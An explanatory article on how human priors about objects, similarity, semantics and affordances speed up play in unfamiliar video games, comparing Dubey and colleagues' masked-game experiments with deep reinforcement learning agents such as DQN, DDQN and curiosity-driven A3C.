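# Human priors and deep reinforcement learning agents in video games played without instructions

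## What players and learning agents know when a game begins

Most people can work out how to win an unfamiliar video game within a few minutes, even when nobody explains the rules. Deep reinforcement learning agents, which are neural networks that learn by trial and error which actions earn reward, often need millions of actions to get as far. Psychologists and computer scientists use that gap to study what people expect of a game before they play it. One method is to redraw a game without its visual cues, which slows people down considerably.

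In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) gave forty people a small platform game, in which a figure runs and jumps between ledges. The screen shows a robot, a princess, brick ledges, ladders, an angry pink creature and some fire. The players had no manual, weren't told which figure they controlled, and got feedback only when they won. They took just under a minute on average, or about 3,000 action inputs. This is unsurprising, because anyone familiar with cartoons would guess that the robot should get to the princess, ladders are for climbing and fire is bad.

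An untrained network receives the same picture as a grid of pixel values, and its controls are a list of unlabeled actions. To the network, the princess and a patch of wall differ only in their pixel values. Dubey and colleagues found that A3C, a standard learning method of the time, had not come close to finishing the game after 10 million steps. A "curiosity" agent, which also earned reward for reaching situations it predicted badly, finished after about 4 million inputs, some 1,300 times as many as people used.

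### Learning from reward alone

Reinforcement learning treats play as a loop. At each step, the agent observes the state of the game (here, whatever is on the screen), takes an action, and receives the next state and a reward, a number that is often zero. A policy is the rule that picks an action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy that collects the most reward over time. Later rewards count for less because each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1. Barto explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that only the immediate reward matters when γ = 0, and that the agent gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

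Q-learning, which Christopher Watkins introduced in 1989, is one way to find such a policy. It keeps a table with one number, Q(s, a), for every pairing of a state s with an action a. The number estimates the total discounted reward that follows from taking that action and playing as well as possible afterwards. In the version that Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-Learning*, set out, the agent observes the state, acts, observes the new state s′, receives its reward r, and then adjusts a single entry:

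Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α × (r + γ × max Q(s′, b) − Q(s, a))

The learning rate α sets how far one experience shifts the old estimate. The "max" term is the highest value in the table for any action b in the new state.

In a corridor of three squares, A, B and a goal, an agent earns a reward of 1 for stepping right from B into the goal and 0 for every other step. If α is 0.5, γ is 0.9 and every entry starts at zero, the target for the first step from A to B is 0 + 0.9 × 0, so the entry for A stays at zero. The step from B into the goal then raises the entry for B to 0.5. On the second trip, the target for A is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 and its entry moves halfway there, to 0.225, while the entry for B rises to 0.75. After the third trip, the entries are 0.45 and 0.875, and over many trips they approach 0.9 and 1.

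Value spreads backwards from the goal only after the agent has reached it. Before then, every target and every entry in the table is zero, so the table gives the agent no reason to prefer right over left. An agent is in this position when a game offers only a terminal reward, which comes when the game is finished. Watkins and Dayan proved that the estimates converge on the correct values, but their proof requires the agent to try every action in every state infinitely many times.

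### What a deep network adds

A game played from pixels has too many possible screen states for a table to be practical. The Deep Q-Network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network that takes in the last four frames and outputs one value per action. Experience on one screen then also changes the estimates for similar screens. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) describes two other features that dramatically improved DQN. Experience replay stores past transitions and trains the network on random samples of them. A target network, a copy of the main network that stays fixed for thousands of steps at a time, supplies the values on the right-hand side of the update, so the target does not shift with every adjustment to the main network.

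The "max" also causes overestimation, because some estimates are too high by chance and taking the maximum tends to pick those out. If every action in a state has the same true value, and the estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the highest of m estimates will be too high by (m − 1)/(m + 1) on average, which is 0.6 for four actions and almost 0.9 for eighteen. Double DQN, or DDQN, reduces this error by using the main network to choose the next action and the target network to estimate its value. On 49 Atari games, the change raised the median score from 93.5% to 114.7% of a human tester's, on a scale where random play counts as 0%. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Deep Double Q-learning*, found that DDQN still overestimates, and their successor to it, which trains two sets of values, beat it on 47 of 57 games.

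Those percentages compare final scores after very long training, so they don't measure how fast players or agents learned. Better value estimates also do little to help an agent that has not yet received a reward.

### Why random play rarely finishes a game

DDQN looks for its first reward by acting at random. With probability ε it picks a random action, and otherwise the one with the highest estimated value. Van Hasselt and colleagues started ε at 1 and lowered it evenly to 0.1 over the first million steps, so after 1,000 steps about 99.9% of choices were still random. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, point out that people generally finished the simple games in their study within 1,000 actions, so over that period people are being compared with an agent that, on this schedule, acts almost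 entirely at random.

Suppose a reward requires N particular actions in a row, and the agent chooses at random among k actions with equal probability. Each attempt succeeds with probability (1/k)^N. With two actions, a sequence of 10 comes up once in 1,024 attempts on average, one of 20 about once in a million, and one of 30 about once in a billion. *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (Salimans and Chen, 2018) uses a toy problem of this kind, in which an agent walks along a cliff and one action moves it forward while the other makes it fall off.

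Real games are easier because many routes lead to the same place, but the chances of passing each stage still multiply. *Montezuma's Revenge* is an Atari game of linked chambers full of traps, and its first reward is a key. Salimans and Chen break the path to the key into five stages: down a ladder, down a rope, down a second ladder, over a skull and up a third ladder. If random play passed each stage one time in ten (an invented figure), it would pass all five once in 100,000 attempts. They report that uniformly random actions actually produce a reward about once in half a million steps. In tests by van Hasselt and colleagues, DQN and DDQN both scored zero on the game, while the human score was about 4,367.

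Even when an agent stumbles on a distant reward, discounting shrinks its value. Van Hasselt and colleagues set the discount factor γ to 0.99 and let the agent act 15 times a second. A reward one minute away is therefore 900 steps off and counts for roughly one ten-thousandth of its full value (0.99^900).

The score of zero results from random exploration, and reinforcement learning agents that explore in other ways do much better. OpenAI's *Reinforcement learning with prediction-based rewards* describes a 2018 agent that earned a bonus whenever a second network failed to predict the output of a fixed, random one. These failures are more common on unfamiliar screens, so the bonus pushes the agent towards new rooms. It averaged about 10,000 points on *Montezuma's Revenge*, more than twice the average human score. Uber's *Montezuma’s Revenge Solved by Go-Explore, a New Algorithm for Hard-Exploration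 Problems* reports a score of over 35,000 for an algorithm with no built-in knowledge of the game.

### Priors and core knowledge

People do not explore at random either, and the usual explanation is that they start with priors. A prior is an expectation that a player brings to a game before any experience of it. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising beliefs in the light of evidence, gives the idea an exact form:

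P(rules | play so far) ∝ P(play so far | rules) × P(rules)

The last term is the prior, which is how probable a set of rules seemed before play began. The middle term is how well those rules predict what has happened since. Tsividis and colleagues apply the formula to whole games, so the rules include the objects, what happens when they touch, and how the player wins or loses.

An accurate prior reduces the number of objects a player has to try. If a screen shows ten objects and touching one of them ends the game, a player with no preference among them will need 5.5 visits on average. A player who gives the princess a 90% chance and splits the rest evenly will need an average of 1.5 if that confidence is justified. If the princess turns out to be decoration, her probability drops to zero, the other nine rise to one in nine each, and the player has wasted one visit. Only a player who had ruled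 out the other nine entirely would be stuck, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

Machine-learning researchers use the broader term bias. Gordon and desJardins quote Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition, which covers any basis for preferring one generalisation to another apart from its fit with the examples. By this definition even an untrained network has biases, so it is a slight exaggeration to say that an agent such as DQN starts from nothing. DQN uses a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across the whole screen. Dubey and colleagues suggest that this biases the network towards treating things that look alike as if they behave alike.

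People's priors may come partly from systems already at work in infancy. Spelke and Kinzler (2007), in *Core knowledge*, argue that human thought rests partly on a few such systems. One represents objects, which hold together, move along unbroken paths and affect each other only on contact. Another represents agents, which pursue goals efficiently. A third represents approximate number, and a fourth represents the distances and angles of the surrounding space. They also proposed a possible fifth system for social partners. Spelke (2024), in *Précis of What Babies Know*, now counts six: places, objects, agents, social beings, number and geometry.

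Much of the evidence comes from how long infants look at things, since they look longer at what they perceive as a change. In one experiment that Spelke describes, four-month-olds watched a rod whose middle was hidden behind a block. Once they lost interest, the experimenters removed the block to show either a whole rod or two pieces with a gap between them. Infants who had seen the two ends move together had taken them for one connected object, but those who had seen a motionless rod showed no such expectation.

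*Violations of physical and psychological expectations in the human adult brain* treats core knowledge as the strongest version of the more general hypothesis that people hold separate expectations about physical things and about minds. Whether these expectations are innate matters less for game studies, because the players are usually adults, and an adult's score cannot show whether an expectation was present at birth or learned at age five. Core knowledge also leaves a good deal out. Spelke and Kinzler found no special system for artefacts in infants, so a player who expects a key to open a door must have learned that.

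### Frames, actions and hours

Researchers count experience in different units, and the differences are large enough to mislead. The Atari 2600 draws 60 frames a second. Agents commonly choose an action once every four frames and repeat it in between, so they make 15 decisions a second, as *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016) calculates. *Go-Explore* (2019) distinguishes the frames the game produces from the frames the agent acts on, because it is often unclear which of the two published figures refer to. The table assumes four frames per step.

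| Amount of play | Game frames | Agent steps | Time at normal speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 3,600 | 900 | 1 minute |
| One hour | 216,000 | 54,000 | 1 hour |
| DDQN's decline from fully random to 10% random | 4 million | 1 million | 18.5 hours |
| DDQN's full training on one game | 200 million | 50 million | 926 hours, or 39 days |

This conversion does not apply to every study. Agents in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (2017) act once every five frames, so they make 40 million decisions in 200 million frames. Playing time also differs from computing time. Van Hasselt and colleagues ran their 39 days of play in about a week on one graphics processor.

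Games built for experiments differ in how long one input lasts. In the robot game, people made 3,000 inputs in just under a minute. That is more than 50 a second, far faster than anyone presses keys, so an input there must be closer to a frame than to a decision. If the agent's inputs lasted as long as people's, its 4 million inputs amount to about 22 hours of play. Tsividis and colleagues equate a few minutes of human play with several hundred actions, so an action in their games is much closer to a key press.

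### Finding the task and carrying it out

The time a player takes to finish a game depends on both task discovery and execution. Task discovery means finding out what counts as success and which rules apply, such as that the princess is the goal and that fire kills. Execution means carrying out the task, which includes timing the jump over the fire. A player can be good at one and poor at the other, but the two overlap in practice, since a player who cannot make the jump will not find out what lies beyond it.

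Salimans and Chen's own agent shows that an agent can need a lot of training even when it has little to discover for itself. They recorded one successful run of *Montezuma's Revenge* and started the agent near the end of it, a single jump from a reward. As the agent mastered each stretch, they moved the starting point further back. In the cliff problem, this method cuts the learning time from exponential in N to roughly N squared. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, the agent reached 74,500 points, slightly above the recorded run, but only after about 50 billion frames, or at least 26 years of play at normal speed. Its skill was also brittle, and its average score fell to 10,000 when the researchers made the game repeat the previous action a quarter of the time.

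How much players have to discover depends on what the experimenter tells them, so "uninstructed" is a matter of degree. For their main study, Dubey and colleagues used a larger game and recruited players through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. They told players to use the arrow keys and finish as quickly as possible, and paid them a dollar for succeeding. The players heard nothing about the goal or the rewards, but they knew the controls and that the game could be finished.

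Learning agents start with different information. Those in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* had 18 actions available and were not told which, if any, had an effect. But an agent's training is built to increase a numerical reward, so it doesn't have to guess that the aim is to win, as people do unless someone tells them. Dubey and colleagues mention the belief that games have goals as a prior they left for later work, and offering players a dollar for finishing confirms that belief before play starts.

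## What people lose when a game's visual cues are hidden

To find out how much the pictures had helped, Dubey and colleagues redrew the robot game with new textures so that nothing resembled a princess, a ladder or a fire. The ledges, dangers and route to the goal stayed where they were. Another forty people played this version and needed about 2 minutes and 6,500 inputs on average, roughly twice as much as players of the original.

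This comparison shows that appearance matters, but not which part of it, because the new textures hid several kinds of cue at once. The researchers therefore built a larger game and masked its cues in different combinations. Masking a cue means redrawing the game to hide it without changing the rules or layout.

### One game in ten versions

In the larger game, the player's figure walks along platforms and climbs ladders to collect a key and then reach a door at the top. Touching an angry pink creature, jumping on spikes or falling below the lowest platform resets the game. The only reward is one point for reaching the door after taking the key. Dubey and colleagues designed the game to pose the same kind of exploration problem as *Montezuma's Revenge*.

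A separate group of 120 people played each of the ten versions, for a total of about 1,200 players. They all got the same sparse instructions and had up to 30 minutes. Nobody could take part twice, which matters because a player who has found the key once knows what to look for in every other version. The researchers compared the versions by how long people took to finish, how many times they died, and how many different game states they visited, which is a rough gauge of how much they explored.

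A semantic prior is knowledge of what a recognisable thing is for, for example that keys open doors. To mask it, the researchers replaced the objects and ladders with blocks of plain colour. Players could still see where things were and pick out the ladders, because these connected the platforms. Another version used misleading pictures. The creature and the spikes appeared as coins and ice cream, the ladders as fire, and the key and door as spikes and enemies.

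An object prior is the expectation that visibly distinct things are worth exploring. To make this prior useless, the researchers filled every space along the platforms in the plain-block version with blocks of different colours. The real objects looked the same as before, but most of the blocks around them did nothing.

An affordance is an action that a surface or object appears to allow, such as standing or climbing. To mask affordances, the researchers left the key, door, creature and spikes recognisable but filled the empty space with textures like those of the platforms and ladders. Players could see what they wanted to reach but couldn't tell where they could walk. Another version also gave every platform and ladder a different appearance. Finding one ladder no longer helped players recognise the next, so they could not rely on the similarity prior, the expectation that things that look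 alike behave alike.

The remaining versions altered how the ladders worked, rotated the screen, reversed the arrow keys, or hid all four kinds of object cue together.

| Version | Minutes to finish | Deaths | States visited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Semantics masked | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Meanings reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Objects hidden among decoys, semantics also masked | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
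| Affordances masked | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Similarity masked, affordances also masked | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
| Altered ladders | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Screen rotated by 90° | nearly 3 | more than original | more than original |
| Arrow keys reversed | nearly 3 | more than original | more than original |
| All object cues masked | about 20 | about 40 | about 27,000 |

Every change slowed people down. The three measures mostly rise together, so they aren't independent evidence of this. In the versions with exact figures, players visited between 1,500 and 1,700 new states per minute, whichever cues they had. This suggests they spent the extra time mostly exploring new places rather than hesitating or retrying one difficult jump.

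### Guessing the goal

With plain blocks in place of pictures, players took 4.3 minutes instead of 1.8. They might have known the goal but kept running into dangers they couldn't recognise, or they might not have known what the goal was. Deaths more than tripled, so the first problem certainly arose. If, for illustration, each death added ten seconds of retraced ground, the extra deaths would explain about half of the extra two and a half minutes.

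In the original game, nearly everyone reached the key before the door. When semantics were masked, only 42 of 120 players did. The other 78 reached the door without the key, and nothing happened. The door looked to them like a coloured block, and they had no particular reason to come back to it later.

Players of the masked version also took longer to get from the key to the door. To account for slower play overall, Dubey and colleagues measured this time as a share of each player's total time, and the share was still significantly larger than in the original game. Someone who picks up a recognizable key knows to look for a door next, but someone who only sees a block vanish on touch has to work out what, if anything, has changed.

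The order of the two visits is the study's most direct evidence about task discovery, and it depends much less on jumping skill than the total time does. But the figure of 42 (35%) has no baseline. The layout determines which block a wandering player is likely to meet first, so the figure could reflect pure chance or a weak preference. The layout was the same in both versions, so the large difference between them must come from the pictures.

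Players took 6.1 minutes when the pictures' meanings were reversed, significantly longer than the 4.3 minutes they took with plain blocks. A plain block is at least worth testing, but a key that looks like spikes gives players a reason to avoid something they need. Players still recovered from the false pictures, which added less than two minutes to the time they took with plain blocks. In terms of Bayes' rule, they gave the true rules a low but nonzero prior probability, and a few deaths from touching coins were enough to change their minds.

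### Finding the next place to look

Knowing where objects are helps players even when they can't tell what the objects are for. A player who touches one plain block on an otherwise clear platform, and sees that it does something, can guess that the other blocks are worth visiting too. Dubey and colleagues describe this as treating objects as sub-goals, which are intermediate targets that break a long search into shorter ones. When decoys filled the platforms, the average time rose from 4.3 to 7.7 minutes and the average number of deaths rose from 11.1 to 20.2. The share of time players spent getting from the key to the door also grew again.

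Players presumably still expected distinct things to matter, but the decoys made that expectation apply to every space on every platform. All these masks likewise remove the cue that makes a prior useful and leave the prior itself intact.

Players took an average of 4.7 minutes with affordances masked and 4.3 minutes with semantics masked, which was not a significant difference. With affordances masked, they could see the key and the door but had to find the floor by trial and error. They had to do this only once per texture, because all platforms shared one look and all ladders another. When the researchers removed that regularity as well, the average time rose to 7.6 minutes.

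A second analysis supports the explanation that players generalised from one ladder to the next. The door is at the top of the game, so height is a fair measure of progress, and the researchers calculated how long players took to first reach each height. They expected steady progress in the original game. With affordances masked, they expected players to start slowly while working out the textures, then climb quickly. With similarity masked too, they expected slow progress all the way up, because each new platform would be as puzzling as the last. The curves followed this pattern. This is better evidence for a similarity prior than total time alone, because a screen that was simply harder to look at would slow players from start to finish in both versions.

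### Unfamiliar ladders, gravity and controls

Three versions kept the pictures the same but changed how objects responded to players' actions. In one, the ladders looked normal, but climbing them required pressing the up key and then alternating left and right. The average time doubled to 3.6 minutes. Some of that increase is unrelated to priors, because the zigzag climb takes more key presses even for someone who knows the sequence. The rest presumably came from players who pressed up, failed to climb and had to work out the sequence, which the pictures didn't show.

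Rotating the game by 90 degrees made things fall sideways. Reversing the arrow keys made the left key move the figure right and the down key make it jump. Each change brought the average time to nearly 3 minutes, with no significant difference between the two. Players in these versions could recognise the key, the door and the dangers at a glance, so most of their difficulty must have been in carrying out the moves.

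Awkward gravity or controls therefore added a little over a minute, while each visual mask added at least two and a half. The comparison somewhat understates how much controls can matter, because a consistent reversal is easy to work out even if old habits persist. A random assignment of keys would have been harder. Dubey and colleagues combined one with masked visuals in a version they tried themselves, and found it extremely hard to finish even though they had played an earlier version hundreds of times.

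### With every object cue hidden

Hiding semantics, objects, affordances and similarity together raised the average time to about 20 minutes and the number of deaths to about 40. Players visited nine times as many states as in the original game, and their paths across the screen looked almost completely random. Gravity and the arrow keys still worked normally. Many players said they could finish only by memorising the game.

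The study's most widely quoted result is that players took over 20 minutes to finish the game when every object cue was masked, up from 1.8 minutes in the original version. It is also the least precise result, because many people gave up before finishing and the researchers don't report how many. They had to raise the pay from $1 to $2.25 to keep others from quitting. MIT Technology Review mistakenly attributed the dropout and the higher pay to the version with hidden objects. Its article also gives the increase as one minute to over 20, but the one-minute figure comes from a different, smaller robot game.

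Dropout probably makes the average too low. If half the players would finish in 15 minutes and the other half in 25, but the slower half quit, the average among those who finish is 15 minutes instead of 20. The 30-minute limit has a similar effect because it cuts off the slowest players, and it matters much more when the average is 20 minutes than when it is two.

The higher pay also complicates the comparison, since it may have attracted different people or kept slower ones playing. Yet the hourly rate fell from about $33 ($1 for 1.8 minutes) to under $7 ($2.25 for 20 minutes). Some people who could have finished may have quit because the task no longer seemed worth the money.

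Although the average is uncertain, the players who finished were still much faster than the curiosity agent, which needed about 4 million inputs to finish the smaller game. Twenty minutes of play is roughly 60,000 inputs at the robot game's input rate. Object cues therefore can't explain the whole difference between people and that agent. The players still knew how gravity and the arrow keys worked, expected the game to have an end, and could remember a route that had worked before.

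### How firm is the ranking?

Dubey and colleagues used these results to rank the priors by importance. Objects came first and similarity second, followed by semantics and affordances, and then knowledge of how to interact with particular objects. They put this knowledge last partly because of the measurements and partly because knowing how to climb a ladder only helps a player who can recognise one.

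Completion times are hard to compare across the versions because the versions build on one another. The version that hides objects also masks semantics, and the version that masks similarity also masks affordances, so the long completion time of each reflects two missing cues. It is fairer to compare each version with the one it was built on.

| Cue removed | Change in average time | Minutes added | Time multiplied by |
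|---|---|---|---|
| Semantics | 1.8 to 4.3 | 2.5 | 2.4 |
| Affordances | 1.8 to 4.7 | 2.9 | 2.6 |
| Objects | 4.3 to 7.7 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Similarity | 4.7 to 7.6 | 2.9 | 1.6 |

Objects still rank first by minutes added, but only narrowly, and similarity ties with affordances. By proportional increase, the two priors at the top of the published ranking fall to the bottom. The same happens with deaths and states visited.

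Whether to compare added minutes or ratios depends on how hiding a cue affects a search. If it adds a fixed amount of work, such as a certain number of extra places to check, it should add a fixed number of minutes. If it makes all exploration less efficient, it should multiply the time. The fully masked version offers a rough test. Hiding semantics and objects added 5.9 minutes to the original time, and hiding affordances and similarity added 5.8. The fully masked game would take 13.5 minutes if these effects added up, or about 32 if they multiplied.

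The actual average of about 20 minutes lies between the two, somewhat closer to the sum. So do the figures for deaths and states. But players had only 30 minutes, so the average could not have reached 32, and dropout probably lowered it as well. The data aren't enough to determine which scale is right, and the order of the priors depends on the scale.

The evidence for ranking objects above similarity is also weak. Players took almost the same time in the two versions, 7.7 and 7.6 minutes, and visited similar numbers of states. Only deaths differed clearly, averaging 20.2 in the object version and 14.8 in the similarity version. That difference may show only that people avoid dangers they can recognise, because the creature and the spikes were recognisable in the similarity version but looked like other plain blocks in the object version.

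The results also depend on how the researchers built the game. The more decoys it had, the more important the object prior would have looked, because a search among ten equally likely places takes 5.5 visits on average, while a search among fifty takes 25.5. Likewise, recognising one ladder by its resemblance to another helps more in a game with many ladders than in a game with two. Testing a single layout cannot separate a prior's general value from its value in that layout.

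Dubey and colleagues tested similarity only after they had filled the empty space with texture. If the platforms had all been different colours against a black background, players could probably have seen where to walk without comparing them. People may rely on similarity mainly when they can't read the scene directly, which is close to how the paper introduces it.

Testing every combination of the four masks would require sixteen versions of the game, and the study includes six. Some of the others are awkward to build, since it is hard to hide that a key is an object while leaving it recognisable as a key. Still, even a few more would show whether hiding a cue reduces performance by the same amount regardless of which other cues are missing.

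Cluttered screens may also be harder for people to look at, whatever they expect to find there. The researchers tested this by training a learning agent on masked versions of the smaller game, and most of the masks made no difference to it. That suggests the masked screens weren't harder for a network to process, but people could still have trouble with clutter that a network handles easily. The finding that each kind of cue helps still holds, since every mask slowed people by a large and statistically significant amount.

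### The comparison with infants

Dubey and colleagues also noticed that their ranking resembles the order in which infants acquire the corresponding knowledge. According to their summary of the developmental research, two-month-olds have a basic notion of objects as connected, bounded wholes. Infants begin to group things by similarity at three to five months. They can tell a walkable step from a cliff at about 18 months, and recognise individual objects quickly and accurately only at 18 to 24 months. In an early abstract for a 2018 workshop, Dubey and colleagues emphasised priors that people acquire by two months of age. MIT Technology Review later reported that the game ranking and the infant order were exactly the same.

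Objects come first and similarity second in both lists, and the other two share the remaining places. This isn't strong evidence, because a random ordering of four items would fit that pattern one time in twelve. The match also depends on the published ranking being correct, and it disappears if we measure each mask's effect as a proportion of the time before it.

The dates are also uncertain, because they depend on which ability represents each prior. Dubey and colleagues acknowledge that young infants show some knowledge of affordances well before 18 months. Choosing an earlier milestone would have moved affordances up the list.

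The infant's notion of an object also differs somewhat from the player's. The infants in the rod experiment relied on movement to see two ends as one thing, but the key, the door and the spikes in the game don't move, and players pick them out by colour. Players also expect distinct things to be worth visiting, which goes beyond perceiving them as connected wholes. Infants' core knowledge may well be a foundation for this, but the game doesn't test whether it is.

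### Later studies with people

Other experiments are relevant to parts of the argument, though they use different games and methods. Tsividis and colleagues gave people simple games in which every object was a plain block of a randomly chosen colour. Players had no key or princess to recognise, but they generally still finished quickly. This is consistent with the idea that people can do without semantic cues when a game is simple and they can still tell objects apart.

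People may need more than visible objects. *Inductive biases in theory-based reinforcement learning* (Pouncy and Gershman, 2022) starts with a model that describes a game in terms of objects and the relations between them. This restriction alone makes learning much more efficient, but the paper found that people have stronger biases, including expectations about which rules a game is likely to contain. Building those expectations into the model made its learning more like people's. *Theory-based reinforcement learning* (Pouncy, 2022), a Harvard doctoral dissertation, likewise found human learning consistent with a range of biases about both the structure and the content of rules.

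Pouncy and Gershman call the second kind semantic biases, but their term covers more than recognising a picture. A player might also think some kinds of rule are more likely than others, even when all the objects are grey squares. Redrawing the screen wouldn't remove this expectation, which may be one reason people could still finish Dubey and colleagues' masked games.

Researchers can also change a game after people have learned it. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025) recruited 128 people online (134 by their count elsewhere) to each play one of 15 Atari games. Each person practised for 10 to 15 minutes, then played the original for 15 minutes and an altered version for another 15. The alterations came from a collection that includes colour changes, static enemies and a version of the road-crossing game *Freeway*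 in which all the cars stand still.

Average scores rose sharply on 11 of the games and noticeably on two more. They fell slightly on *Bank Heist*, where the alteration added police cars that constantly chase the player but also increased the reward for robberies. They fell more clearly on *Ms. Pac-Man*, which had a new maze. Blüml and colleagues suggest that players were tired or had come to rely on a safe route through the old maze.

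The researchers chose most of the changes to make the games easier, and everyone played the altered version last, after more practice. So the higher scores don't measure how well people cope with a game of equal difficulty, though they do show that people could usually keep using what they had learned when the game changed. Adapting to a changed game differs from working out an unfamiliar one, because these players already knew what they were trying to do.

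Semantic masking also impairs AI models that have learned from human pictures and text. In *VLM-Guided Experience Replay* (2026), a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text, scores a learning agent's stored experiences so that the agent can learn more from the useful ones. The researchers redrew the frames that went to the model but not the ones the agent saw, giving objects either misleading pictures, such as a key that looked like lava, or abstract patterns. Both changes slowed the agent's learning and reduced its final success rate. Like the people in Dubey and colleagues' study, the model had used the objects' appearance as a source of useful information.

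### When the obvious goal is the wrong one

The masking results measure how much worse players do when the cues they would guess from are hidden. Dubey and colleagues also built a small game in which a confident guess hurt players. The screen showed a robot and a princess, and some of the empty space contained hidden rewards. Reaching the princess ended the game.

Thirty people played the game. They immediately assumed the princess was the goal, went straight to her and finished without exploring the space where the rewards were. An agent that chose its actions at random collected almost four times as much reward on average over thirty runs.

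The people did what they set out to do, but the score was based on something else. The random agent hadn't worked out the task either. It scored higher only because it happened to wander through some of the hidden rewards before reaching the princess.

A player who guesses wrong about the goal usually just wastes a trip to the wrong object. Here, touching the princess ended the game, as players who mistook her for the goal would expect, so the only evidence they had seemed to confirm their mistake.

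In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) recorded people thinking aloud while playing ARC-AGI-3, a set of abstract puzzle games with no stated goals. The recordings show how players normally correct mistaken beliefs. One player took an object for a teleport pipe like those in the *Mario* games, tried to use it, and dropped the idea when the game didn't respond as expected. The researchers identified 15 firm but mistaken beliefs about how the games worked and saw players correct 11 of them. They analysed only completed games, so the count leaves out anyone who gave up because of a mistaken belief.

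It's also debatable whether the thirty players made a mistake. Searching an area that looks empty is worthwhile only if the chance of finding something, multiplied by its value, outweighs the time and risk involved. These players had not been told about the hidden rewards, and nothing on the screen suggested any. Going straight to the princess is sensible for someone who wants to finish quickly. The random agent did better because the researchers had placed rewards where it could stumble on them and wandering carried no penalty. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, where a wrong step is often fatal, moving at random almost never earns a reward.

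## How deep RL agents respond to masked and altered games

The smaller robot game gives the most direct comparison in Dubey and colleagues' study because both people and the curiosity agent finished it. The agent needed about 4 million inputs on both the original and the redrawn version. That was roughly 1,300 times as many as people needed on the original, but only about 600 times as many on the redrawn version, where people needed 6,500.

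Redrawing the game halved the ratio, entirely because people took about twice as long without the hidden cues. A factor of 600 remains, and the experiment doesn't show how much each cause contributes to it. Some of it may come from priors that the new textures didn't affect, such as how gravity and the arrow keys work. Some probably comes from differences in how people and networks learn, since a person can remember one fatal fall and avoid the next, while a network changes its behaviour through many small adjustments.

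Both ratios also depend on what counts as an input. If the agent repeated each action for four frames and the researchers counted only its decisions, the ratios would be four times as large. The counts for people stop when they first finish the game, whereas training counts often continue until the agent finishes reliably. These uncertainties affect both versions of the game alike, so the halving is more trustworthy than either ratio.

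### A reward for failed predictions

Without curiosity, the agent is plain A3C. Its network has two outputs, a probability for each action and an estimate of the reward to come. When an action leads to more reward than the estimate, training makes that action more likely. Like the Q-learning table, A3C has nothing to learn from until it reaches a first reward, because no action turns out better than expected. This is why A3C was still nowhere near the end of the robot game after 10 million steps. Breadth-first search, which tries every sequence of actions in order of length, did no better. With four possible actions, there are almost 17 million sequences of just 12 actions.

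*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) showed that A3C struggles more when the first reward is farther away. The agent had to explore a nine-room maze in the shooting game *Doom*, where the only reward was one point for finding a vest. Plain A3C could learn the maze when each attempt began at one of 17 places chosen at random, because some were close to the vest. When every attempt began 270 steps away, it scored zero.

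Their solution keeps A3C and adds a second source of reward, which the agent computes at every step:

1. An encoder, which is a small convolutional network, turns the last four frames into a list of 288 numbers, φ(s). The frames are grey and only 42 pixels wide and high.
2. The agent acts, and the encoder turns the resulting screen into a second list, φ(s′).
3. An inverse model guesses from the two lists which action the agent took. Its mistakes train the encoder to keep information about whatever the agent's actions affect.
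4. A forward model predicts the second list from the first list and the action.
5. The agent receives a reward in proportion to the forward model's squared error.

In symbols, with φ̂(s′) for the prediction and η for a constant that sets the size of the reward:

curiosity reward = (η / 2) × ‖φ̂(s′) − φ(s′)‖²

The double bars and the square mean the differences between the two lists are squared and added up. Suppose each list has two numbers and η is 1. If the forward model predicts (0.5, 0.4) and the new screen gives (0.2, 0.8), the reward is half of 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.125. The forward model learns from its error and might predict (0.3, 0.7) the next time, which reduces the reward to 0.01. A3C maximises the sum of this reward and the game's own, so it gains more by moving to places the forward model still predicts badly.

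The inverse model is meant to keep the agent from being distracted. An agent rewarded for mispredicting raw pixels could collect rewards forever by watching leaves move in the wind. When Pathak and colleagues filled 40% of the picture with random noise, their agent still found the vest, while a version that predicted pixels did much worse. None of the agents given random numbers in place of the curiosity reward reached the vest, so an arbitrary bonus isn't enough.

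Curiosity doesn't always work, though. The agent found the vest reliably from 270 steps away, but from 350 steps away only 66% of its runs succeeded. In *Super Mario Bros.*, with no reward from the game, it learned to dodge enemies and crossed more than 30% of the first level. But it never got across a pit that takes a precise sequence of 15 to 20 key presses to clear, so it never received the reward for seeing what came next.

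### Four masked versions

To check whether masked screens were simply harder to process, Dubey and colleagues trained the curiosity agent from scratch on four more versions of the smaller game, which separately hid semantics, objects, affordances and similarity. The agent's results did not differ significantly from those on the original game when semantics, objects or affordances were hidden, but it needed nearly twice as many steps when similarity was hidden.

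The design nearly guarantees the first of these findings. Redrawing the game changes how every screen looks, but each old screen still corresponds to one new screen. A Q-learning agent that used a table instead of a network would have the same entries under different labels and make the same updates, so none of the four masks could affect it. A network can respond to a mask only because it generalises, meaning that what it learns on one screen changes its estimates for others.

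Dubey and colleagues attribute the effect of the similarity mask to the convolutional network's bias towards treating similar-looking objects the same way. If every ladder looks different, the network has to learn about each one separately. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it, for example by training a network that doesn't share filters across the screen.

The curiosity reward may also have contributed. In the *Doom* maze, the version that predicted pixels learned slowly when the starting rooms had 17 different textures, and Pathak and colleagues suggest that more textures make prediction harder. A forward model may likewise take longer to learn platforms that all look different, which would keep the agent exploring places it has already seen.

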